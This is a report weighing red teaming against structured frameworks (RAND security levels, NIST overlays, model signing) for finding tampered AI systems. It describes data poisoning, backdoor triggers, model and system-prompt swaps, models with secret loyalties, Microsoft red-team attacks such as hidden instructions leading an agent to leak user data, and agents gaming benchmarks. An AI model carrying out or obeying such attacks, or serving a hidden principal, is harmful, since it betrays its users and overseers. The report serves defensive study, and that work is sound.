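# Red Teaming and Structured Security Frameworks for Finding Compromised AI Systems: The Arguments and the Evidence

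## What a compromised AI system is, and two ways to look for one

A compromised AI system is one whose data, weights, software or instructions someone has changed, secretly or without permission, in a way that alters what the system does. (The weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine its answers.) Such a system can write code and answer questions much as before and serve the wrong party only occasionally, so finding the compromise takes a deliberate search.

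People look for compromised AI systems in two ways. One is red teaming, in which people or AI agents test a system by acting as attackers or searching freely for faults. The testers choose their steps as they go, and critics call this ad hoc. The other way, which these critics prefer, is a structured framework, a fixed set of controls, records and checks that an organisation must be able to show it has carried out. Both sides want assurance, which is justified confidence that a system has a stated property, backed by evidence that others can check. They disagree about which approach finds more of the actual tampering.

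### Where tampering can sit

Information security has three classic aims: confidentiality (keeping secrets secret), integrity (keeping data and systems authentic and uncorrupted) and availability (keeping them running). *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) gives an example of each failing in AI: a thief steals a model's weights, someone plants a backdoor in a model, and an attacker floods a data centre with traffic until it stops responding. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a certain input, the trigger, is present. Every compromise, including a planted backdoor, is a failure of integrity. Banerjee and Aarne think integrity gets too little attention. By contrast, outages cost companies money immediately, and the research organisation RAND already has a framework for defending against weight theft.

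Not every failure of integrity is a compromise, though. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, uses "integrity violation" for any attack that makes a system misperform in the attacker's favour. This includes prompt injection, in which the attacker slips instructions into text that the model reads. But a user who persuades a chatbot to break its rules hasn't changed the chatbot, and the next user gets the same system. The distinction is less clear for AI agents that keep notes between sessions. An instruction that gets into those notes remains there in later sessions, and it seems right to count that as a change to the system.

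The training data is the easiest part of an AI system for an outsider to change. Data poisoning means adding harmful examples to this data so that the model learns a behaviour the attacker wants. Vassilev and colleagues explain that some training sets are lists of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and put new pages there. An outsider who tries this cannot be sure that the pages will get past the developer's filters or have the intended effect. Usually only an insider can reach the smaller, mostly private datasets that developers use after the main training run, although Banerjee and Aarne suggest that users could gradually shift a model from outside by giving a thumbs-up to wrong answers.

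An attacker can also target the model's weights instead of the data. In a model swap, the attacker trains a poisoned model elsewhere and replaces the real one with it. The attacker can also publish a rigged model for other developers to build on. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors survived both the later developer's fine-tuning (further training for a particular job) and extra safety training.

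Attackers can also target the software around a model. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says that language models need end-to-end integrity, and that people can tamper with both a model's weights and the code that turns them into answers. Software used in training is vulnerable too. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attacker who replaces a developer's data filter with a less accurate one, so that poisoned data gets through later.

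The last place is the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer puts ahead of whatever the user types. A swapped prompt could contain the trigger for a backdoor, so that a model that behaved well in every test would misbehave as soon as it was deployed. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) raises the suspicion that leading AI companies do not yet reliably prevent people from swapping the weights or prompt of a widely deployed model. If so, swapping either one is probably easier than poisoning data.

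### Signs of tampering, and why weights offer so few

Network defenders use the term "indicator of compromise" for a visible sign that someone has tampered with a system. *Indicators of Compromise (IoCs) and Their Role in Attack Defence* (Paine, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2023), an Internet Engineering Task Force document, lists the common ones, including internet addresses and domain names that turn up in traffic or logs, and the hashes of malicious files. A hash is a short string that a computer calculates from a file's contents. The same file always gives the same string, and a small change gives a different one.

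These signs are specific enough to share. When the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and its industry partners investigated APT33, a hacking group that the industry regards as state-sponsored, they circulated nine hashes and email subject lines, five internet addresses and seven domain names. Any organisation could search its network for those 21 items, and could also search for past activity if it had kept its logs.

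But the most precise signs are also the easiest for an attacker to change. Recompiling a malicious program gives it a new hash. An attacker's general methods are much harder to change, but they take defenders a lot of work to recognise, and Paine and colleagues say that less precise signs are more likely to flag something innocent. In January 2023, AlienVault, an open exchange for such information, had about 5.5 million hashes of one common type and 631 entries that described a group by its combination of methods, which gives an idea of the difference in effort.

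For an AI model, a hash helps against a model swap, because the defender can compare the hash of the model in service with that of the model the developer approved. It helps much less with earlier compromises. The weights change constantly during training, so there is no stable hash to check. If the training was poisoned, a hash taken afterwards will match the poisoned model, which will then pass the check. Fine-tuning a known bad model would change its hash, so a list of such hashes would no longer catch it, even though the backdoor might well survive.

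Some crude tampering with weights is detectable. If an attacker sets weights to zero, the zeros are visible, and if an attacker adds random noise, the model's prediction error jumps compared with saved copies. But poisoned data can leave "no obvious fingerprints", as Banerjee and Aarne put it. Nobody can yet read a set of weights the way a reviewer can read a line of malicious code, although researchers are working on it.

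The network around the model may look normal too. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, data and model poisoning need not involve malware, a stolen password or a break-in, and when an attacker manipulates a chatbot into giving away another user's data, the exchange looks like any other successful request in network traffic. Paine and colleagues argue that defenders can use an indicator only if they have a source to extract it from. This explains why *Defending AI Systems*, a framework from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends that organisations log prompts, model activity, the tools an agent runs and changes to its memory. These logs at least give an investigator something to examine. For the model itself, the most likely indicator is an abnormal response to a particular phrase, which testers will find only if they happen to try that phrase.

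### From sabotage to secret loyalty

The attacker's goal determines what a tester has to find. Sabotage makes a model less capable, less reliable or more expensive to run. Banerjee and Aarne think that performance monitoring and ordinary benchmarks will usually expose it. They class everything else as "subversion", where the model's own behaviour advances the attacker's interests. Some forms of subversion are much harder to detect than others.

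Ideological bias is comparatively easy to detect. A model poisoned to favour the Chinese Communist Party will do so consistently, and evaluators can reveal the bias by repeatedly asking about sensitive subjects. It is harder to show that someone introduced the bias deliberately, because a model can also pick up bias from ordinary training text, and people disagree about what a neutral answer would be.

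A backdoor with a fixed trigger has no visible effect until the trigger appears. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a military drone that works normally until its camera detects a particular marker on the battlefield, and then fails to engage. The trigger could also be a random string, or signs that the model is working on US government code. Vassilev and colleagues point out that the trigger must be rare in normal use, or users would become suspicious. Testers who stick to normal use will therefore rarely encounter it.

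A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition to advance the interests of a particular person or body, whom researchers call the principal. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* contrasts this with a standard backdoor, where the attacker decides in advance both what sets the model off and what it then does. An attacker planting a secret loyalty supplies only a goal, such as "advance X's interests", and the model works out when and how to act, so there may be no fixed trigger to search for. Testers can instead go through the governments, companies and powerful people who might plant a loyalty, since that list is long but finite. They need many scenarios for each name to tell steady favouritism from noise.

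In practice, loyalties and backdoors overlap. Forethought notes that a loyalty can stay inactive until a user gives a password. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes a model trained to favour one politician by encouraging users with extreme views to act on them when doing so would help that politician. With everyone else, it behaves like a normal assistant. This behaviour serves a principal, as a loyalty does, but it also has a fairly fixed condition and response, like a backdoor.

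Researchers disagree about how near the broader kind is. Banerjee and Aarne judged that the models of the time could not yet scheme on an attacker's behalf, but expected that to change soon. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* reports that researchers can already train proof-of-concept loyalties into models with public weights, and that these loyalties evade black-box auditing, in which the auditor sees only inputs and outputs. White-box auditors also see the weights and the model's internal activity. Both claims can be true if the existing examples are narrow, like the politician's model.

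A definition of compromise has to account for who might compromise a system. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* treats the leaders of AI projects as the greatest risk, ahead of officials and foreign adversaries. A chief executive can authorise almost any change, so the definition has to cover secret changes as well as unauthorised ones.

### Three activities called red teaming

"Red teaming" is an unhelpful term here, because people use it for three different jobs.

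The oldest meaning of red teaming is the attack exercise. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, traces the term to Cold War military simulations in which red stood for the enemy. NIST's security glossary still defines a *red team* this way, as a group with permission to imitate an adversary's attack on an organisation to show what a successful attack would do and which defences work. At an AI company, such a group might try to get into the training data.

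Since about 2023, "red teaming" has more often meant adversarial prompting, which is writing prompts to make a model behave badly. At the DEF CON hacker conference that year, thousands of people signed up to try this on eight language models. They tried, for instance, to get a model to confidently give a wrong answer to a maths problem or reveal a fake credit card number. CSET welcomed the publicity but thought the name was misleading, because security red teams break into systems and this exercise was closer to stress testing.

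The remaining job is to look for tampering that may already be there. Network defenders call their version of this threat hunting. They assume an intruder may have got past the existing defences and search for traces.

The dispute between red teams and frameworks is about this search. The other two activities are only indirectly relevant to it. An attack exercise can show that an outsider could have reached the weights, which is useful, but not whether anyone did. Adversarial prompting mostly finds faults that nobody planted. It could reveal a backdoor by luck, but the tester might still mistake it for another case of a model breaking its rules.

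Research papers add to the confusion by using "red team" differently. In the experiments that Forethought proposes, the "red team" plants the flaw and the "blue team" looks for it. So the people whose work critics call ad hoc red teaming may be called the blue team in these papers.

### From the checklist to the free search

A structured framework consists of controls, which are safeguards that an organisation commits to. Some controls prevent tampering, such as a rule that several people must approve a new model before it goes into service. Others create records, such as a log of every filter that staff have applied to the training data. Good records give data and models provenance, a verifiable account of where they came from and who changed them. A third kind of control is a check, such as comparing a running model's hash with the approved one. Model signing, the subject of one of the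 two frameworks in OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks* (2025), combines a record with a check. The developer attaches a cryptographic signature to the model, and anyone who receives the model can test whether the file has changed since the developer signed it.

Comparing hashes requires no judgement from the tester, but most other work requires some. In canary testing, for example, staff choose examples they know to be malicious and check whether a data filter catches them. Threat hunting, a control in NIST's main catalogue of security controls, leaves much more to judgement. Open Security Architecture's *RA-10 Threat Hunting* gives the wording as "Search for indicators of compromise in organizational systems", at a frequency the organisation sets, so the hunter decides most of how to search. Carnegie Mellon University's *Threat Hunting* (2023), a set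 of training slides, reports that some practitioners believe that scanning for a list of known indicators is not hunting and that a hunt cannot be put into a script or flow chart. The slides note that people in the field disagree about this.

Red teaming can also be structured. Vassilev and colleagues define AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort", and Microsoft lists red teaming among the parts of a repeatable and auditable approach. Banerjee and Aarne recommend using red-team exercises and NIST frameworks together. "Structured" and "open-ended" are therefore best understood as two ends of a scale. Testing is more structured the more its planners decide beforehand about the target, the steps, the schedule and what would count as a result.

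### What counts as a real problem

If a tester reports that something is wrong with a model, somebody may have tampered with it. The tester may instead have found a weakness that would allow tampering, such as a training set that any employee can edit without leaving a record, or the report may be a false alarm.

Compromises and weaknesses are both real problems, but counting them together is misleading. Framework reviews and attack exercises are designed to find weaknesses and can produce long lists of them. A hunt for compromises may take weeks to find one backdoor, or may find nothing because the system has none.

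False alarms are harder to recognise in AI than in a network. Paine and colleagues note that a connection to a server that criminals are known to use may be innocent, because the server may also have legitimate uses. An investigator can usually follow that up. With a model, the odd behaviour is often the only evidence. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* mentions a deployed model that regularly consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Either a secret loyalty or an accident of training might produce this behaviour. The developer should fix such an accident, but reporting it as tampering would be a false positive.

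Missed compromises are even harder to count, because a backdoor that nobody finds is never recorded. Researchers know for certain how many there were to find only in an auditing game, an experiment in which one team plants a flaw in a model and another team tries to find it without being told what it is.

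## The arguments for and against open-ended red teaming

Most published arguments about AI red teaming concern adversarial prompting rather than the search for tampering. Some of them also apply well to that search, though others hardly apply, because people looking for a planted backdoor use much the same method as people testing prompts. They try something, watch how the model responds and decide what to try next.

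### Results that nobody can compare

Critics mainly complain that "red teaming" describes no particular procedure. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six publicly reported exercises and surveyed 104 research papers. The exercises tested Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Anthropic's Claude and various models at the 2023 DEF CON event. All took place before 2024, so they are evidence only of how the practice began.

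The exercises had little in common. Some teams did one round of testing and others did several. One team looked for risks to national security, but teams were more often asked to find "harmful" behaviour in general. Crowdworkers and conference visitors spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, whereas two developers kept testing for six or seven months before release. The organisers of three exercises published examples of their findings, but nobody published the full cost. Every exercise turned up problems, but no developer held back a model because of them.

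The research papers varied just as much. In 20 of them, people wrote and judged the prompts by hand, and in 42 they had help from AI models. Another 14 used an automated search that keeps altering a prompt until the model fails. The remaining 28 targeted a chosen weak point, in some cases by poisoning the training data. Two thirds of the papers dealt only with harms that people disagree about, such as hate speech. Just 19 dealt only with behaviour that everyone would call a fault, a less-studied group that includes leaking private data and planted backdoors.

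These findings matter because outsiders can rely on a test only if they know what it covered and can compare it with other tests. Red teaming has no agreed scope, method or form of report, so a company that announces it has red-teamed a model has told outsiders very little. Feffer and colleagues think that offering red teaming to regulators as an answer to every worry "verges on security theater", though they do not call the practice useless.

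This objection is stronger when testers are looking for a compromise. If one team finds a backdoor in one model and a second team finds nothing in another, nobody can tell whether the second model is clean or the second team was less skilled. Feffer and colleagues also noticed that some testers with limited time kept returning to the same kind of harm because it easily produced harmful answers. That habit is a poor way to find a backdoor, since a competent attacker puts one where answers are hard to get.

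The best reply comes from the same paper. In all six cases, developers had already evaluated the models in other ways, but red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that "other more systematic methods seemed to miss". This is real but limited support for open-ended red teaming, because nobody had compared the two approaches with equal time and access, and the organisers chose what evidence to publish.

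Better reporting can also fix part of the problem. Feffer and colleagues offer a bank of questions for red teams to answer: which version of the model they tested, what attacker they had in mind, what resources they had, and whether someone else could reproduce the work. Answering these does not restrict what testers may try. But better reporting won't remove the harder part of the problem, which is a trade-off in how specific the instructions should be. Specific instructions steer testers towards problems the planners already thought of, while vague ones produce findings that are less relevant to real use.

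### Reading a clean result as a guarantee

CSET (2025), drawing on a workshop it held in December 2024, is more concerned with how people interpret the results. Red teaming indicates how a model might fail, but people treat it as a guarantee of safety. "We will red-team this model for safety" sounds like a promise that the model will be safe afterwards. Testers can find weaknesses but cannot prove that there are none. Their results also apply only to the version they tested, which the developer may update the following week.

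A failed search is weaker evidence against a backdoor than against weak safety training. A model with weak safety training will usually misbehave in response to many different prompts, so a few hundred failed attempts are some evidence that its training is sound. A backdoor may respond only to a single phrase, so failing to find one means little unless the reader knows how often the same searchers succeed when a backdoor is present.

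Defenders of red teaming can fairly answer that the fault lies with readers who take a clean result as a guarantee, and that frameworks invite the same mistake. A poisoned model can pass a hash check, and a certificate showing that it passed looks much like a guarantee. Frameworks do have one advantage over red-team reports, which may record only that skilled people looked for problems. A framework's records list the checks that staff carried out, so a careful reader can work out what they left unchecked.

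CSET's proposed remedies would narrow this difference. One is to test a version of the model without its safeguards alongside the normal version, to give testers a baseline. Another is to measure how much a tester must edit a prompt to get past the safeguards of each version of a model. An equivalent for detecting tampering would be to secretly include a model with a known backdoor among the models under test and see whether the team finds it.

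CSET also points out that red teaming is subjective, because the company running an exercise predicts what might go wrong, then picks the testers and scenarios to match. This matters a great deal if the company's own leaders are among the suspects, as Forethought thinks they should be. Bringing in outsiders helps only partly. Feffer and colleagues note that conflicts of interest may keep internal teams from ever recommending that a release be blocked, while external teams often have no power to block one. Structured frameworks have the same weakness when the company keeps its own records.

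### The model and everything around it

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) argues that most AI red teams work too narrowly because they mainly test finished models. According to the paper, red teaming began as a way to challenge the assumptions behind an entire plan, and AI systems can fail because of decisions people made long before anyone wrote code. The paper proposes adding a "macro-level" exercise that follows a system through seven stages, from the first idea through design, data, development, deployment and maintenance to retirement. At the design stage, for instance, the red team would ask how someone could corrupt or intercept the flow of data. The paper also cites research that most AI experts fail to consider threats from insiders.

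A tester at a chat window cannot inspect the data filter, the training software or the code that runs the model. This is one of the better criticisms of open-ended red teaming as a way to find compromised systems.

Open-ended red teaming doesn't have to be limited to writing prompts, and some teams do more. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) recommends attacking whole systems, based on the work of Microsoft's AI red team, which had tested more than 100 products by October 2024. In one operation, the team scanned a video-processing service and found an outdated copy of FFmpeg, a common video-processing program. An attacker could have uploaded a specially made video to make the service send requests to Microsoft's internal resources. A team that only wrote prompts would have missed this flaw because it had nothing to do with the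 AI model.

However, a checklist might well have found the same problem for less money, because a routine software inventory should catch an outdated program with a known flaw.

### Testing without a specification

In February 2025, the hacker conference DEF CON and the University of Chicago published a *Hackers' Almanack* whose first main section is titled "AI Red Teaming is Bullshit". Sven Cattell, who leads the conference's AI Village, makes a more careful argument than the title suggests. He writes that the public cannot properly red-team a model because nobody has adequately documented what the model is supposed to do. Without a specification, a tester who gets a strange answer can't tell whether it is a fault. Model cards, the documents that developers publish to describe their models, were meant to fill this gap but mostly don't.

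Cattell had just run an exercise designed to avoid the problem. At DEF CON in August 2024, hackers tested OLMo, an open language model, against documentation that deliberately claimed too much. A flaw was any unexpected behaviour "outside of the defined intent and scope of the model design". According to *To Err is AI* (2024), 495 participants produced 200 flaw reports in two days and won $7,400 of a $10,000 prize pool. The Almanack gives the payout as $7,850 and adds that the top earner had never heard of model evaluations before the event. Cattell expects a good report to give a narrative with statistical proof, so one lucky prompt is not enough.

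The previous year's exercise had gone worse. AI Village's *Generative Red Team 3*, the announcement of a later event, acknowledges that the 2023 contest "did not lead to the discovery of unknown flaws". The format changed between the two events as well as the documentation, so the documentation may not explain all of the improvement. In 2023 the organisers set the tasks, as in any capture-the-flag contest, and this may have contributed to the disappointing result as much as the missing documentation did. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* (2024) found the second event "less flashy and more procedural". In effect, hackers had more freedom to choose what to look for, though the rules about what counted were stricter.

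Anyone looking for tampering needs a specification too. The deployed model described earlier regularly consulted one person's views before answering political questions. If its developer had published a specification for how the model should handle such questions, a tester could at least have reported a clear departure from it. The specification would not have shown whether somebody caused the departure on purpose.

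Cattell's proposal amounts to putting a structure around open-ended testing rather than replacing it with a specification. He writes that evaluations probe for known problems while red teaming looks for unknown ones, and that every description of a model will leave something out. He proposes a disclosure programme like those software companies already run, where outsiders report flaws, sometimes for a bounty, and the developer has to deal with them.

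The Almanack's policy section goes further, saying that "a collection of great hacks has not resulted in systems being made secure" and calling for systems that are secure by design. This is a reasonable complaint about security in general, but it applies less to a search for compromises, because a team that finds one real backdoor has done its job even if the company's training pipeline is no safer.

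### The road that software security took

A more historical argument comes from the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning's *No Security Meter for AI* (2026). The security writer Bruce Schneier reprinted its summary in his post *On AI Security* (2026) under the words "Good report". Gary McGraw, a co-founder of the institute and author of several books on software security, used the same text to announce a talk in November 2026.

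According to the summary, software engineers first judged security by black-box penetration testing, which means hiring people to break in from outside. They then learned to analyse the code and the risks in a system's architecture. Over about 30 years they arrived at process standards such as the Building Security In Maturity Model, which covers what a company does to make its software secure. The institute compares AI security today with software security in 1998, when the industry was preoccupied with penetration tests and one common type of memory bug. If AI security develops the same way, red teaming is an early stage that the field will outgrow.

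One difficulty with the analogy is the middle step, since nobody can yet read a model's weights the way engineers read code. A company that went straight from outside testing to process standards would have good records of how it built a model but no dependable way to inspect the model itself.

Process standards did not replace red-team attacks in ordinary software. Majumdar and colleagues point out that NIST's main catalogue of security controls includes specific controls for red-team exercises. The institute says a similar shift will "probably" work for AI, but adds that no process will produce a meter that measures how secure an AI system is.

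The institute's own criticism of benchmarks supports the case for open-ended red teaming. It cites UC Berkeley research that achieved near-perfect scores on eight prominent tests of AI agents without completing a single task. If researchers can game fixed tests this way, an attacker who knows which checks a developer runs can try to build a backdoor that passes them.

### Attackers who change their plans

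The case for open-ended testing begins with the fact that an attacker picks a method after looking at the defences. A checklist can include only the methods its writers knew about, so a tester who can change plans halfway through imitates an attacker better than one who can't.

Bullwinkel and colleagues give two examples from Microsoft's work. After trying various other techniques, testers found that a model that reads both images and text usually refused illegal requests typed as text, but often complied when they laid the malicious instructions over a picture. To test how persuasive another new model could be if a criminal used it, the team got it to adopt a scammer's goal, then connected it to speech software to create an automated phone scammer. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that benchmarks can't help with a harm this new because they measure harms that people have already defined.

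Part of a good counterargument comes from the same paper. One of Microsoft's eight lessons is that real attackers mostly use simple techniques. If so, a well-kept list of those techniques should catch many of their attacks. Microsoft has also automated much of its testing with PyRIT, a tool with stock prompts, ways of disguising them and ready-made attack strategies. Running a library of known attacks at scale is close to using a checklist. But the team still relies on people to choose targets, judge specialist material and design attacks that combine several weaknesses.

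The argument also needs some adjusting before it applies to tampering. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot can keep changing the prompt until it works, but someone who poisons a model may have to do so months before the developer tests it, with no chance to respond to the testers. However, this attacker can study the developer's published checks beforehand, and Banerjee and Aarne warn that adversaries could design backdoors to evade detection methods. The defender therefore benefits from a test whose steps the attacker could not have read. This seems to be the best reason for open-ended testing of possibly compromised models, and it depends more on the testers' unpredictability than on their skill.

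Microsoft's record does not yet directly support using open-ended red teaming to find compromised systems. The paper describes five cases in detail: the image trick, the scam caller, a chatbot's replies to users in distress, gender bias in generated pictures, and the video flaw. All five are weaknesses or unwanted behaviour rather than compromises.

### Controls that work separately and fail together

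A second argument for attacking systems is that reviewing controls one at a time can miss how they interact. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, point out that interactions between secure parts can make a system vulnerable. Engineers can also build a secure system from insecure parts if they put the right controls around them.

In one of Microsoft's operations, for example, testers used prompts in a less common language to get a system to reveal the names of its internal functions. They then hid instructions in material the system would read, which led it to write a script calling those functions. They ran the script and extracted private user data. An inspector who examined the language model, the functions and the data store separately might have approved all of them.

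Attackers can exploit the same kind of gap. Even if a developer verifies the weights and tests the model, and both controls work as intended, an attacker can still swap the system prompt afterwards for one that contains a trigger.

A defender of frameworks could say that nobody needs a live attack to notice this. Analysts can find such gaps on paper using the architectural risk analysis that the Berryville institute describes, and they can consider many routes, while an attack demonstrates only the one that the team took. But this applies only to gaps that the analysts think of. A successful attack also shows that the route works on the system as people actually run it, which a diagram may not prove.

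### Borrowing rules from network security

One remedy for ad hoc AI red teaming is to copy the more systematic practices of network security, as Sinha and colleagues recommend. Red teams in that field work under rules of engagement, which fix in advance what the team may do and to which systems. They write down a threat model describing the attacker they are imitating. They also have established procedures for disclosing what they find, and shared libraries of tools. AI teams could adopt these practices with less effort than it would take to invent their own.

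AI red teams and network red teams have had surprisingly little contact, even though a real intruder would be willing to attack through either an AI component or the network. Sinha and colleagues draw on a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on network red teams. None of the AI papers reported the preparatory stages of an engagement, such as agreeing its terms or scanning the target, and none of the network papers reported an attack on an AI component.

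Some people object that AI differs too much from ordinary software and that rules from network security would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers do not care whether a weakness counts as an AI problem or a software problem. This reply is persuasive for attack exercises but less so for finding a backdoor that is already in a model. As Sinha and colleagues note, ordinary vulnerabilities tend to come from specific, isolated mistakes, whereas a model may fail only in rare situations, sometimes because of particular pieces of data whose effect appears much later. They admit that it is often unclear how to find such failures. Rules of engagement would make the search easier to report and repeat, but testers would still not know where to look.

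### Exercises and standards together

Banerjee and Aarne, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, recommend both approaches. They want the US government to run red-team exercises at leading AI companies and NIST to write voluntary security standards that cover, for example, data provenance and proof that the approved weights and system prompt are the ones in use.

The proposed exercise has two parts because few people can both break into a company's systems and use that access to corrupt a model, as a typical attacker must. Teams from the intelligence agencies would attempt the break-in, aiming for the training data, the computing clusters and the development pipeline. Separately, specialist security firms would receive access as though the break-in had succeeded, and would try to sabotage a model or plant hidden behaviour in it.

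The second group would work on a replica of the training pipeline, in an isolated cluster with representative saved copies of models, because attacking a real training run could ruin the model and waste millions of dollars of computing. In the first rounds the attackers would have every advantage, including full access, plenty of time and knowledge of the defences. Later rounds would take these away step by step, to find out how much security the defenders need to detect and block an attack. Unlike most red-team exercises, this part would measure detection as well as weakness. Banerjee and Aarne say they are not sure a replica is realistic enough.

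Banerjee and Aarne are even more doubtful about red-teaming poisoning during pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of text. The poison has to survive all the later training, which may remove it. An exercise that stops after pre-training could therefore count an attack as successful even though later training would have removed the poison. If the poison does survive and the developer cannot train it out, the developer may have to start the whole run again, at enormous cost. Banerjee and Aarne say they do not know how to red-team such attacks. This leaves a serious gap, because public training data is also what outsiders can reach most easily.

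Banerjee and Aarne cite as a precedent Eligible Receiver 97, a classified exercise that the US Department of Defense held in 1997. A red team from the National Security Agency simulated coordinated attacks on military networks and critical infrastructure. The team used only publicly available tools and off-the-shelf equipment, yet the existing defences proved inadequate. Banerjee and Aarne credit the findings with prompting the creation of the body that eventually became US Cyber Command, and they hope for a similar effect in AI. The exercise shows that a red team can expose weaknesses and move a bureaucracy to act on them, but the team was not searching for intruders who had already got in.

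The proposed programme would start with one or two volunteer companies and add two or three more in its second year. By the third year, the government could make the exercises compulsory for developers with large federal contracts or those it designates as critical infrastructure, while the written standards would remain voluntary. The results would be classified, but participants would share anonymised lessons.

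### Claims that evidence could settle

Much of this dispute is about what people want from a test. A regulator may prefer a less impressive result if it can be compared across companies, and no experiment will show that preference to be wrong. But the two sides also make or assume several factual claims.

1. Testers who choose their own steps find more planted compromises than testers who follow a fixed procedure, given the same model, access and time. An auditing game with two groups of testers could decide this, provided that it also includes clean models and counts false positives.

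2. Different red teams reach the same verdict on the same model. If several teams independently find the same backdoor, the complaint about comparison is largely a complaint about paperwork. If one finds it and the rest do not, a clean report from any single team is weak evidence.

3. An attacker who knows the fixed checks can get a backdoor past them, but not past testers who improvise. Researchers could give the people planting the flaw a full description of the checks and then compare how often each method still finds it.

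4. Real compromises usually leave traces outside the model, in logs, file hashes or access records. Reports of actual cases can show how investigators first noticed something wrong. Frameworks have the advantage if it was usually a record, and free probing has it if it was usually the model's behaviour.

5. Organisations that follow a framework suffer fewer compromises, or discover them sooner, than similar organisations that do not. Supporters of red-team exercises make the same claim for theirs. Breach and insurance records could test both, as long as the comparison allows for the fact that careful organisations are more likely to do either.

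## What the security frameworks require and what they leave out

Security frameworks include two kinds of control against tampering. Some make tampering harder, such as a rule about who may edit a dataset. Others are checks that would give different results on a tampered system than on a clean one, and only these can reveal a compromise. Most of the controls in the main frameworks are of the first kind. It also matters who runs the checks, because the people who tampered with a system may be employees or even leaders of its developer.

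### RAND's levels and the attackers behind them

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five security levels, each by the attacker a developer at that level should be able to withstand. The attacker is an amateur at the first level and a lone professional hacker at the second. Banerjee and Aarne propose integrity protections for the third to fifth levels, where the attackers are far better equipped.

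| Level | Attacker | People | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Criminal hacking groups, well-funded terrorists, disgruntled employees | About 10 | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operations by many foreign intelligence agencies | About 100, for roughly a year | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000, for several years | Close to $1 billion |

RAND designed the security levels to stop theft of model weights. Controls that keep a thief from copying the weights will often also keep a saboteur from overwriting them. But an outsider can poison public web pages without entering the company's systems, so a developer could meet level 5 and still train on poisoned data.

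*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the levels from weights to the techniques and know-how behind them. The experts consulted for the paper thought that spying through people and exploiting careless staff or weak procedures were highly feasible for attackers at every level. These methods seem just as relevant to tampering. The two lowest levels amount to good security habits. Level 3 adds an insider-threat programme and checks on suppliers, while levels 4 and 5 may call for shielded facilities, government-standard vetting and limits on researchers' travel. The paper describes what each level would take, but companies decide whether to adopt it, and the scheme has no inspector to check their compliance.

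The frameworks' central principle is compartmentalisation, which means that few people know the whole of anything valuable. This protects well against theft, but its effect on tampering is mixed. Banerjee and Aarne recommend dividing the work on data filters between teams so that no ordinary insider understands the complete pipeline. They concede that this concentrates power in the few researchers who understand it. If one of those researchers corrupts the pipeline, fewer colleagues know enough to notice.

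Banerjee and Aarne's standard would cover data provenance, model versions, access and insiders. It would also cover proof of the right weights and system prompt, and proof of which written specification the developer trained the model to follow. Banerjee and Aarne don't assign these controls to levels, so a company cannot yet tell what it would have to do to withstand 100 attackers rather than 10. The standard wouldn't require audits, but government buyers could use it as a benchmark.

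A few of Banerjee and Aarne's proposals could reveal tampering. For example, staff would periodically re-hash stored data. Developers would also run automated black-box and white-box tests on every checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved during training) instead of waiting for the finished model. These tests would amount to a routine search for backdoors, although Banerjee and Aarne think black-box tests are unlikely to find even a basic one.

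### NIST's two unfinished projects

NIST is still working on two sets of guidance for AI security. It renamed both in the autumn of 2026, after an executive order required federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

NIST's Cyber AI Profile, since renamed the Cyber SI Profile, adapts the agency's general guide to managing cyber risk. Its three parts cover securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. Only the first directly concerns compromised AI systems. Farmer and Abutouq write in *Cybersecurity Insight* that NIST released a preliminary draft in December 2025 to gather comments before an initial public draft. NIST then held three online working sessions in April and May 2026. After the renaming, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* page still listed the project's status as "Reviewing Comments".

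The other project is more concrete. It produces overlays, which are selections of controls from NIST's main catalogue, SP 800-53, each adapted to one type of system. The team starts with the attacks in Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy and looks for existing controls that would counter each one. NIST (2026) published an outline of the first overlay in January, with 11 controls worked out as examples and 48 more proposed by name.

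Several of the 11 controls would make tampering harder. For example, an organisation would give each training pipeline its own identity and restrict it to the datasets and models it needs. Automated monitoring is the control most relevant to detection. Under the draft wording, monitoring tools track every interaction with the training data, and "automated methods identify attempts to subvert the model", including by poisoning. NIST does not name a method that can do this. An organisation could install a monitoring tool, record the control as complete and still miss every poisoned example.

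The longer list includes integrity checks, provenance, proof that components are authentic, and penetration testing. Threat hunting and red-team exercises are in the main catalogue but not in the outline. NIST describes the list as incomplete, so they may be added later.

The outline covers predictive AI, such as software that forecasts when machinery will break down or screens job applicants. Separate volumes will cover generative models and the companies that develop AI, where a planted loyalty would matter most. The outline also assumes a system whose failure would do moderate rather than severe harm, although NIST plans to revisit this. NIST intended to publish drafts of the first two volumes by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026, which ended in June. On 20 October, the page for NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* listed only a 2025 concept paper and the January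 outline. NIST hopes to finish the series in 2027.

### Signatures and supply-chain levels

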